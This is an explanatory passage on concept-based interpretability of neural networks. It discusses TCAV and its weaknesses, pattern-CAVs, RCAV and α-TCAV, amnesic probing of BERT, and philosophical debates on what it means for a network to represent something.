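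They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the score for the picture concept both rose with the noise level. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score follows what a network uses, but it is an easy case because the caption examples had all their other pixels shuffled and so had almost nothing in common with the picture examples. Stripes and dry grass, by contrast, often appear in the same photograph.

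Kim and colleagues used the same networks to compare their method with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. Fifty people recruited online saw photographs with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The test used two kinds of map and the two networks with the lowest and highest noise. Participants correctly identified the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

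This is a poor result for saliency maps, at least for this question. The study compared people's reading of the maps with the TCAV scores themselves. None of the participants saw any TCAV scores, so the result doesn't show that people understand them better.

The last experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4. At level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high score even though it is more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, possibly because it gave this sign too much weight. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight at level 1, but the team didn't change the network to test whether this would fix the error.

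### Examples that carry a second property

A CAV represents whatever separates the two sets of photographs, and the analyst's label may describe only part of that. If most of the striped photographs show shirts, the CAV may point partly towards clothing. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement. They studied it with Elements, a collection of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, in which they controlled how often properties occurred together.

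In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" then showed no positive association, and for the class "striped triangles" only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In a second version, only triangles could be red. The two CAVs became more similar, and "red" now also had a high score for striped triangles, although the class was not defined by colour.

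Nicolson and colleagues argued that the score for red was misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using colour. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Since every red shape in this version was a triangle, a network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. Testing the network on red squares would be a stronger check.

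The comparison images can cause similar trouble. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular blood vessels. The linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random comparison images, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. But with the labelled images, CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they used the same comparison images.

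Nicolson and colleagues concluded that nobody should interpret the scores from these CAVs, because the vectors didn't seem to represent the concepts they were named after. The scores still looked convincing, since many were consistent across layers and irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. Checking that a score is plausible or significant doesn't detect this problem. They recommend first comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and being suspicious if those of opposite or unrelated concepts look alike.

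### Disagreement between layers and positions

Testing the same concept at two layers may give opposite answers. Nicolson and colleagues found that in Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The linear classifiers were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer, so the concept was easy to read from both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network, but tests at earlier layers suggested no sensitivity.

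They also proved that finding better CAVs isn't enough to fix this. Two CAVs are consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations has exactly the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. This is possible for every input only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with each step along the first CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition.

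A TCAV score requires much less than exact consistency, since only the signs have to agree. To measure agreement, Nicolson and colleagues recorded whether each layer's score was above or below the average score of random CAVs. Their consistency measure is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ImageNet, so on average more than 90 per cent of the layers agreed. However, 23 per cent of the cases in Elements and 14 per cent in ImageNet had a value of 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

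A concept's score at one layer is usually similar to its scores at other layers. Scores that disagree aren't necessarily wrong, because different layers may represent different aspects of a concept and use them differently. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and it seems right to report any disagreement instead of choosing the layer with the clearest result.

The position of a concept in the example photographs affects the CAV because the activation vector has separate entries for each position on the image grid. If all the photographs have stripes on the left, the CAV's largest entries will mostly be for positions on the left. The analyst can see this by reshaping the CAV into a grid and calculating its length at each position. Positions where the length is close to zero contribute almost nothing to the score.

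Nicolson and colleagues made use of this by training a network with a class for striped triangles on the left of the image, and making separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. The left-hand CAVs had high scores, while the right-hand ones often didn't differ significantly from random CAVs. If position isn't meant to matter, the analyst can flip some of the example photographs. In the melanoma network, this made the classifiers for dark borders, dark corners and rulers more accurate.

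### The classifier's normal and the concept's direction

The direction that best separates the classifier's two groups may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a layer has two units, and stripes raise the first by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so the direction for stripes is (1, 0). Brightness varies between photographs and raises both units equally. The first unit alone can't reliably identify stripes, because a bright photograph also activates it. Subtracting the second unit from the first removes the effect of brightness, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) separates striped from unstriped photographs perfectly.

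Now suppose that the zebra logit depends only on the second unit and has the gradient (0, −1). Stripes don't affect that unit, so the true sensitivity is

0 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 0

But along the classifier's normal it is

0 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 1

or about 0.71 after scaling the CAV to length 1. The sensitivity is positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 for a concept that has no effect on the logit.

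Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, identified this problem and demonstrated it with simulated data. Their model was insensitive to the concept by construction, but the sensitivity along the classifier's normal changed with the angle of the irrelevant variation. They proposed replacing the normal with a pattern-CAV, which for a concept that is either present or absent is simply

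mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it

In the two-unit example, if brightness is the same in both sets, it averages out and gives the correct result, (1, 0).

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that were identical except for the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a timestamp. The difference between the activation vectors of the two images gave the concept's true direction. Pattern-CAVs were closer to this direction than classifier normals were, in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets they constructed.

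They also used artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as the wings or the beak, with the other parts chosen at random. A network that classified these birds had to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With pattern-CAVs, the average distance from 0.5 was the maximum, 0.5, in all three networks. Classifier-based CAVs reached the maximum in only one. This measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a score of 0 would also have counted as perfect, but sensitivity maps showed that the pattern-CAVs picked out the right parts of the birds with a positive effect.

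This is strong evidence for using the difference of means when the direction matters. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifiers for deciding whether an image contains a concept, because classifiers better separate images with the concept from images without it. The difference of means also still includes a second property if that property differs between the two groups. If the striped photographs in the two-unit example were also brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference would be (1.5, 0.5), and the sensitivity before scaling would be −0.5. The analyst would conclude that stripes lower the "zebra" score, although the effect comes entirely from brightness.

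### A straight line and a very small step

TCAV simplifies by representing a concept as a single direction and measuring the response to an infinitely small step along it. This gradient can be misleading about larger steps, for instance if the logit rises at first and then falls.

Pfau and colleagues addressed the second simplification with Robust CAV, or RCAV. It moves the activations a set distance along the CAV (10 units in their experiments), runs the rest of the network, and records the change in the class's probability. They compared both methods on a network that detects cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. In training, they raised the contrast of the cancerous images so that the network could learn to use contrast as a clue. To measure the network's actual sensitivity to contrast, they changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and recorded how much the prediction changed.

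RCAV ranked the images by their sensitivity to contrast almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for TCAV was −0.09, no better than chance. But this result comes from an early layer where TCAV did particularly badly, putting only 45 per cent of pairs of images in the right order. In three deeper layers it ordered 68 to 70 per cent of pairs correctly, which is better than chance but still below RCAV's 83 to 91 per cent. The comparison is also of sensitivities for single images, whereas Kim and colleagues designed the TCAV score to describe a whole class.

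RCAV keeps the first simplification, as it still uses one direction per concept. On pictures of clothes with different textures, RCAV put only 64 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 53 per cent for TCAV, and it worked in only two of the layers. Pfau and colleagues traced this to how the network represented texture. Changing the texture moved the activations in different directions for different pictures, so no single vector could describe the change well. Other researchers have replaced the direction with a curved region of activations or a non-linear function, which makes the method more complicated.

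### Making the scores repeatable

Two analysts with the same network and the same striped photographs can get different scores if they draw different random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random photographs, so using ten times as many reduces it to a tenth. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models agreed with the theory.

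The TCAV score doesn't always become more stable as the CAV does. Some photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign, which switches the photograph between counting fully toward the score and not counting at all. In most of the settings that Wenkmann and Garreau tried, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant even as the CAV became more stable.

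They recommend using the difference of means with as many random photographs as possible when the analyst needs a stable direction. This method gave the lowest variability for a given amount of computing, and they cite other researchers' measurement that it is about 46 times faster. When the analyst needs a stable score, they recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the results, much as Kim and colleagues had done. The variance is then inversely proportional to the number of runs.

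Schnoor and colleagues took a different approach and changed the score itself. In α-TCAV, a photograph contributes a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of its sensitivity:

contribution = Φ(α × sensitivity)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets how steep the curve is. For the five sensitivities in the earlier example, α = 1 gives contributions of about 0.82, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.00, which average 0.52. With α = 10 the average is 0.76, and the average approaches the ordinary TCAV score of 0.8 as α grows.

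A sensitivity just above or below zero now contributes about a half, so small changes in the CAV no longer matter much. The choice of α matters, as the example shows. Schnoor and colleagues derived two values for it, assuming that the sensitivities follow a normal distribution. One gives the same average result as dividing the photographs among several runs, with no more variance, and needs only one CAV. The other makes each contribution equal to the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

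They therefore question dividing the photographs among several runs, since each run then has fewer photographs and a noisier CAV. This doesn't really contradict Wenkmann and Garreau, whose advice is for the ordinary score. Averaging several runs helps if the analyst counts signs, but with a smooth score one well-estimated CAV may be enough. Even the smooth score limits the influence of large values. The sensitivity of −3.0 can't contribute less than 0, so the score is still 0.52 even though the mean sensitivity is negative.

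Some newer methods also use the difference of means. *ConEx* (2026), which maps where concepts appear in an image, builds its CAVs this way because they withstand small disturbances better than those from classifiers. It isn't clear how much the choice of method matters in ordinary use. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the different methods gave very similar CAVs, but Pahde and colleagues found clear differences. The classifier's settings may explain some of this disagreement, because a classifier that heavily penalises large weights tends towards the difference of means.

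Work in 2025 and 2026 has made CAVs faster to compute and their scores more repeatable, but it has done less about the choices analysts make beforehand, such as which layer and comparison examples to use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still says that the right layer depends heavily on the concept and the network. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn that a CAV can depend strongly on the comparison examples, which are chosen rather arbitrarily. Using more photographs of the same kind doesn't remove that dependence. If the striped photographs mostly show shirts and the random ones don't, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a direction that still mixes stripes with shirts.

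## The difference between what a feature means and what it does to the output

Feature visualisation is about what a feature means, and TCAV is about how a concept affects the output. This division doesn't hold for feature interpretation and concept testing in general, because these two methods each combine three separate choices in a particular way, and other methods combine them differently. Treating the three choices as one leads to mistakes about what a result shows.

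### Three contrasts

Researchers can start from a feature or a concept, and can measure either what activates a feature or what the feature changes later in the network. Someone also has to describe the feature or concept in words, either before or after the measurement.

The table compares five methods on these points. One is ablation, in which a researcher removes a feature, for example by setting its activation to zero, and records how the output changes.

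| Method | Starting point | What it measures | Who supplies the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | A unit or direction | Which inputs activate it | A viewer, after seeing the pictures |
| Ablation | A unit or direction | How the output changes without it | Whoever named the unit, if anyone did |
| Probe | A concept | How well a simple classifier can read it from the activations | The analyst, beforehand |
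| TCAV | A concept and a class | How often a small step along the CAV raises the class's logit | The analyst, beforehand |
| Attribution | One output for one input | How much each pixel or unit contributed | Whoever reads the result |

Probes and TCAV start from the same kind of material and get their words from the same source, but they measure different things. The linear classifier that produces the CAV in TCAV is itself a probe. Its accuracy shows how readable the concept is, while the TCAV score concerns the concept's effect on the logit. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, draw the same distinction and also measure how a network arranges concepts relative to one another. In two ImageNet classifiers, for example, cats and dogs produced more similar activations than cats and cars did. This comparison doesn't show what later layers do with those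 activations.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by starting point. Section 2.1 covers reverse engineering, which "identifies the roles of network components", and section 2.2 covers concept-based interpretability, which "identifies network components for given roles". This is close to the distinction between feature interpretation and concept testing, but it doesn't separate meaning from effects, because both sections include methods for studying each. Section 2.1 includes methods for finding what activates a component, such as feature visualisation, and methods for finding what the component changes, such as ablation. Section 2.2 begins with probes, which the paper warns detect only correlations, and recommends following them up with causal experiments.

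Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, come closer to treating the two contrasts as one. They describe concept-based work as top-down and mechanistic work as bottom-up, and add that mechanistic work, unlike concept-based work, aims to uncover causal relationships. This may fairly describe the two communities' ambitions, but it doesn't fit the two methods from 2017, since TCAV is top-down but measures an effect on the output, while feature visualisation is bottom-up but measures no such effect when applied to a single unit.

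### A zebra classifier with four units

An invented classifier shows how far the measurements can diverge. Its last layer before the output has four units, which detect stripes, grass, captions and a photo agency's watermark. The zebra logit is

zebra logit = 2 × grass + 3 × watermark

Such a classifier could do well on photographs like those in its training set if most of the zebras there stood on grass and many of the pictures came from that agency.

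Feature visualisation produces pictures of stripes, grass, lettering and the watermark, and a viewer names all four units correctly. But the pictures don't show that two of the units have no effect on the zebra logit, because the optimisation uses only the part of the network before each unit.

Now an analyst tests the concept "striped" with photographs of striped things that all happen to be on grass. Suppose the four activations average (5, 4, 0, 0) for these photographs and (1, 1, 0, 0) for the random ones. The difference is (4, 3, 0, 0), which has length 5, so the CAV is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). The gradient of the zebra logit is (0, 2, 0, 3) for every photograph, because the logit is a simple weighted sum. The sensitivity is therefore always

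0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 3 × 0 = 1.2

Every zebra photograph has a positive sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 1. But raising the stripe unit alone does not change the logit, because the whole 1.2 comes from grass.

The gradient is correct, and a step along this direction does raise the logit, but calling the direction "striped" is a mistake. If the analyst had used striped and random photographs with equal amounts of grass, the CAV would have been (1, 0, 0, 0), and the sensitivity and TCAV score would both have been 0.

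The red triangles in the Elements experiments are a real case of this kind. Schut (2025) includes those experiments in a doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, and treats locating a concept in a network and verifying that it influences the network's behaviour as separate stages.

The caption unit has a clear meaning and no effect on the zebra logit. It might still matter for another class, such as "comic book", so "no effect" always refers to a particular output. The watermark unit has the largest effect per unit of activation, but the analyst never tested it, and its weight in the CAV for stripes is zero. A researcher who ablated the units one by one would find its effect without having to think of watermarks, if some of the test photographs had watermarks.

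### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a zebra photograph has no watermark and produces the activations (5, 4, 0, 0) and a zebra logit of 8. The logit's sensitivity to the watermark unit is 3, so adding a watermark would raise the logit. But the watermark unit contributed nothing to this result, and the entire 8 came from grass.

Sensitivity answers the question "Would more of this raise the logit?" Contribution answers "Did what was present raise it?" For a logit that is a weighted sum, the two are linked by a simple formula:

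contribution of a unit = gradient × (activation − baseline activation)

The baseline represents the alternative for comparison, often an activation of zero.

The same distinction applies to stripes in a classifier that uses them. Suppose the zebra logit is now 2 × stripes, and the stripe unit's activation is 0 for a photograph of a plain brown horse. The logit's sensitivity to stripes is 2, but stripes contribute 0 to it. A TCAV score doesn't measure contribution either, because it counts sensitivities whether or not the concept appears in the photographs. A high score for the concept "red" and the class "fire engine" doesn't show that the fire engines in the photographs were red, or that their colour helped the network recognise them.

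The opposite can happen when an output is saturated, meaning it no longer responds to further increases in a feature's activation. Suppose the logit rises by 5 for each unit of stripe activation up to 2 and then stays at 10. For a zebra photograph with an activation of 4, the gradient is 0, so the logit's sensitivity to stripes is 0. But removing the stripes would lower the logit from 10 to 0, so they contribute 10. If every zebra photograph has an activation above 2, the TCAV score for stripes is 0, even though the logit depends only on stripes.

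A larger step towards stripes, as in RCAV, wouldn't change the logit either. To change it, the analyst would have to step in the other direction and remove some of the stripes.

Attribution methods have their own ways of dealing with saturation. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Bereska and Gavves list, averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual input. Applied to the stripe unit, the path runs from 0 to 4. The gradient is 5 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 2.5, and

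2.5 × 4 = 10

which is the right contribution. With a baseline of 3 instead of 0, the answer would be 0, because a zebra with slightly fainter stripes would get the same logit. Neither answer is wrong, but a contribution means little unless the analyst also reports the baseline.

Real networks are harder to analyze than this one-unit example. Sharkey and colleagues warn that many gradient-based attribution methods give only a first-order approximation, which is sometimes poor, and that some have produced maps that don't depend on the model at all. Changing or removing activations avoids the approximation but can put the network in a state it never reached in training, where it may behave strangely. Contribution is still the right thing to estimate to explain why a particular scan received a high disease grade. Sensitivity is more useful for predicting how the grade would change if the scan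 showed more of some sign.

### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews evidence that networks represent concepts as directions, therefore separates claims about representation formation, which a probe can test, from claims about representation use.

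In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested both what features mean and what they do to the output in BERT, a language model that learns to predict hidden words from the words on either side. They removed six grammatical or semantic properties of words from BERT's activations, one at a time, and measured whether BERT became worse at predicting words. If BERT uses a property, removing it should make the predictions worse.

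To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and then deleted the part of each activation vector that lay along the classifier's weights. In the three-unit layer from earlier, the vector (2, 1, 5) has an activation of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and deleting that part gives

(2, 1, 5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5)

The new vector has an activation of 0 along that direction. But another direction may still carry some of the information, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeated the deletion. They stopped when a classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

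Deleting any part of a vector may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They then gave BERT the correct labels for the missing property and retrained the last step of the network. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to account for the damage.

The table gives the main results, in per cent. BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal. Its accuracy was this high because it could see the words it had to predict.

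| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
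| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Probes could also easily identify broad part of speech, and removing it lowered performance by 32 percentage points. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the drop in performance, although six is too few to establish much about a correlation.

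The results for phrase boundaries apply to the last step of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use this information earlier. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random information. For phrase ends, the middle of the network mattered most. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little, but much less than the probe's accuracy suggests.

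How well probes could detect a property at a layer also did not always match how much removing it there harmed the output. With the words visible, probes could detect broad part of speech at every layer with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. With the words hidden, removing it did particularly large harm around layer 3, although probes could detect it accurately only near the final layers.

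Removing information about broad part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy much more for some kinds of word than for others, a difference that a single average would not have shown. Accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 per cent, while accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. In the sentences that the team inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of".

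However, INLP has a serious weakness: it can delete so much that it is hard to tell whether the output changed because the target property was lost or because of general damage. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from BERT's activation vectors, which have only 768 entries. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. In its version of INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for grammatical relations and detailed part of speech, and targeted removal did more harm only for broad part of speech.

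They then tried two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average activation with that label and the average of the rest. This is much like the difference of means that Pahde and colleagues proposed for CAVs. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Neither method removed more than 45 directions, and removing that many random directions left BERT's accuracy at about 94 per cent.

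Targeted removal now did more harm than random removal for all three properties. With mean projection, accuracy fell to 79 per cent for grammatical relations, 65 for detailed part of speech and 87 for broad part of speech. With LEACE, it fell to 87, 71 and 90, in the same order. These results support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are far smaller than the original figures suggested. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell by 7 to 15 percentage points instead of 87.

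Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to repeat the experiment for phrase boundaries. But accuracy didn't fall in the original phrase-boundary experiment, so removing too much can't explain that result. A better objection is that INLP may have removed too little, because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and BERT might use phrase boundaries in a non-linear form.

Removing information also doesn't correct for badly chosen examples. In the four-unit classifier, the photograph with activations (5, 4, 0, 0) has a logit of 8 and an activation of 6.4 along the mislabelled "striped" CAV. Deleting the component along that CAV leaves (−0.12, 0.16, 0, 0), and the logit drops to 0.32. The logit drops only because the deletion removed grass, but an analyst would conclude that the classifier relies heavily on stripes.

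Giving the correct labels back might not expose the error. A retrained zebra classifier could do well if given a reliable "striped" label, whether or not it used stripes before. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure could remove other properties and that the retrained network might use the labels to make up for the loss. They also advised caution about causal interpretations, because a classifier may pick up anything that correlates with the labels.

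### Whether effects belong to meaning

Some researchers would object to the claim that the caption unit has a clear meaning but no effect. In their view, a feature's effects are part of what it means, so a description based only on what activates it is incomplete.

Sharkey and colleagues take a moderate version of this view. They write that a description of a component's functional role can cover what activates it, what happens afterwards, or "preferably both". They treat each description as a hypothesis that should predict, among other things, what will happen when someone ablates the component. The description "detects captions" may correctly predict when a unit is active, but it doesn't predict how removing the unit will affect any class.

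A stronger version comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, who draws on the philosophy of cognitive science. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

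To test whether a system's activations contain information about a property, the experimenter checks whether a probe can predict the property from them. To test whether the system uses that information, the experimenter changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. To test whether the system misrepresents the property, the experimenter changes the activations so that the probes' answers move towards the correct one, and checks whether the output improves.

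Harding illustrates this with a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher thinks this is because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing the other properties. If the explanation is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

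By these criteria, the caption unit carries information about captions but doesn't represent them for the task of recognising zebras. The watermark unit meets all three criteria. If a sign on a fence activates it by mistake and a horse gets a high zebra logit as a result, setting the unit to zero would improve the output.

Other definitions of meaning don't mention effects. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) defines a set of units as denoting a property if a second model can predict the property from their activations with performance above some threshold. On this definition, the caption unit denotes captions, whatever the rest of the network does with the unit's activation.

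The choice of threshold matters a lot. Allen trained a network to choose which chess piece to move, then trained a linear model to predict from the network's activations whether White had more material. The linear model was right 77 per cent of the time, but White had more material in 76 per cent of the positions, so always answering yes would have done almost as well.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the philosophical theories behind this position, on which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. If such a theory is correct, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation, and researchers don't also need to show that the network uses that information.

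Some philosophers accept only some of Harding's criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires accuracy, which corresponds to her information criterion, and use, but considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, and objects to making representation depend on a particular task because this makes explanations less general. If representation depended on the task, the caption unit might represent captions when the task is to recognise comic books but not when it is to recognise zebras, even with the same activations.

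The objection is right that "meaning" can reasonably include effects. The better definition depends partly on what the description is for. Knowing what activates a unit is enough to predict when it will be active, but explaining why a photograph was labeled "zebra" also requires knowing how the unit affects the logit. Harding herself describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

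Changing the definition doesn't make the measurements interchangeable. Harding requires a probe to show that the information is present and an intervention to show that the network uses it. In BERT, probes found information about phrase boundaries, but interventions gave little or no sign that the network used it. A TCAV score can't replace a test for use either, because the CAV may not match the concept.

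Testing whether a network uses information is also hard to do properly. Nobody can train probes for every other property, so an experimenter has to choose which ones to hold steady. Harding accepts that the evidence will come in degrees as a result. If the experimenter changes an early layer, a backup mechanism later in the network may hide the effect, which would make information that the network normally uses seem unused.

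Sometimes no intervention can change one property without changing another. Harding suggests that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. The four-unit classifier differs because it has separate units for stripes and grass. Only the analyst's photographs mixed them, so better photographs would correct the CAV. But if a network had a single unit that responded equally to both, because they always appeared together in training, better photographs could reveal the mixture but couldn't separate it. "Stripes" and "grass" would then both be incomplete names for the unit.

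## What a list of human concepts leaves out and what it secures

A unit that responds equally to stripes and grass has no exact name in English. An analyst with a list of ordinary concepts might test for stripes and for grass, get a positive result for both, and never find out that the network treats them as one thing. Some researchers think that such mismatches are common and that no list of human concepts can fully describe a network.

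### The coverage argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A concept test covers only a concept that someone thought to name.
2. Networks may use other properties, including some for which people have no word.
3. Therefore, even a full set of passed tests does not describe the network.

Each test covers only the concept it names, so a test for stripes can't show that the network also relies on a watermark. TCAV scores also don't add up to a fixed total. If "striped" scores 0.9 and "grass" scores 0.8, there is no remainder to show the analyst that something is missing.

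The second premise is a claim about real networks, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives two examples. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them. The name "floppy ear" fits them all, so it doesn't distinguish them. The other is the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which most people have seen but which has no good name. A network might well have a feature for it. The article adds that networks may also learn abstractions that are alien to people. It calls putting features into words "lossy", which is why its semantic dictionaries use pictures.

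These examples support the argument less than they seem to. TCAV defines a concept by examples, so an analyst could collect photographs of sunlight on water and test for it without having a word for it. To study the ear detectors, the analyst could train a relative CAV on photographs of droopier and less droopy ears. The analyst would first have to know that the distinction was worth testing, and in this case pictures of the units revealed it. Only an alien abstraction, which people couldn't recognise even from examples, would be impossible to study with any concept test, and the article gives no example of one. So the examples show that people will probably leave concepts off the list, but showing that networks also use properties people can't grasp would require separate evidence.

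### Nineteen engineers and a zebra

Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, tried to measure what people leave off their lists of concepts. They built a program that searches for concepts automatically. It starts from 20 words or phrases related to a class, uses an image generator to make pictures from them, and adjusts the generator until the pictures get a high TCAV score. For zebras in GoogLeNet, the top three sets of pictures came from the words "stripes", "running" and "mud". The "running" pictures showed trees and matched the background of the zebra photographs.

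Taparia and colleagues showed these concepts to 19 machine-learning engineers and asked which ones mattered to GoogLeNet for recognising a zebra. All 19 chose stripes and some chose mud, but most missed running. The team concluded that engineers can't think of all the concepts that matter to a network.

The conclusion is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. It reports no exact counts for mud and "running". Every option was a concept the program had found, so an engineer who ticked everything would have got a perfect result. The study also treated a high TCAV score as proof that a concept matters, although the program had adjusted the pictures to raise that score, so an engineer who left out the trees may have been right. Afterwards, 18 of the 19 agreed that the explanation had helped them understand the network, but nobody tested whether they could predict its behaviour.

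In a larger survey, 50 people each saw ten class images. Each image came with one generated concept and one taken from photographs of the class, and people could choose either, both or neither. Computer science graduates familiar with explainability missed the generated concept 65 per cent of the time, and other people missed it 92 per cent of the time. The two groups missed the concept taken from photographs 10 and 7 per cent of the time, respectively. The comparison is a little unfair because a patch of zebra is an obvious clue to a zebra, and the survey has the same problem with TCAV scores. Still, the results suggest that people often fail to recognise a high-scoring concept when they see it, and recognising a concept is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

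### What machines represent and what people represent

Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, has since argued that there is a more fundamental problem than forgetting to test for trees. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk at a workshop on AI alignment, Kim (2023) described two overlapping circles, where M is everything that machines represent and H is everything that humans represent. The part of H outside M is what only humans represent, and the part of M outside H, written M − H, is what only machines represent.

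Kim's example of a gap between two vocabularies is the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. To explain it properly, she would have to teach the listener a lot about Korean culture. Her example from M − H is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players still discuss the move, but Kim said they don't know how to generalise the idea behind it.

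In her view, interpretability researchers had tried to force everything in M into H. "I believe that we pretended M is H because we didn't have anything better," she said. She included feature visualisation and methods that score pixels in this criticism, and said that her own work fell into many of these categories.

This criticism clearly applies to TCAV, since the analyst takes every concept from H. It also applies, less obviously, to feature visualisation. That method doesn't start from a human concept, but it relies on a viewer recognising something in the picture, which works only if the feature is close to something the viewer already knows.

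Most of the evidence in the talk concerned saliency maps. In one experiment, the maps looked almost the same after researchers had randomised the network's weights. Kim also described a proof that many attribution methods can do no better than guessing when predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output. These failures are serious, but they would be just as serious if machines and people had exactly the same concepts. They support her other recommendation, that researchers set a clear, measurable goal, better than they support the claim that M and H differ.

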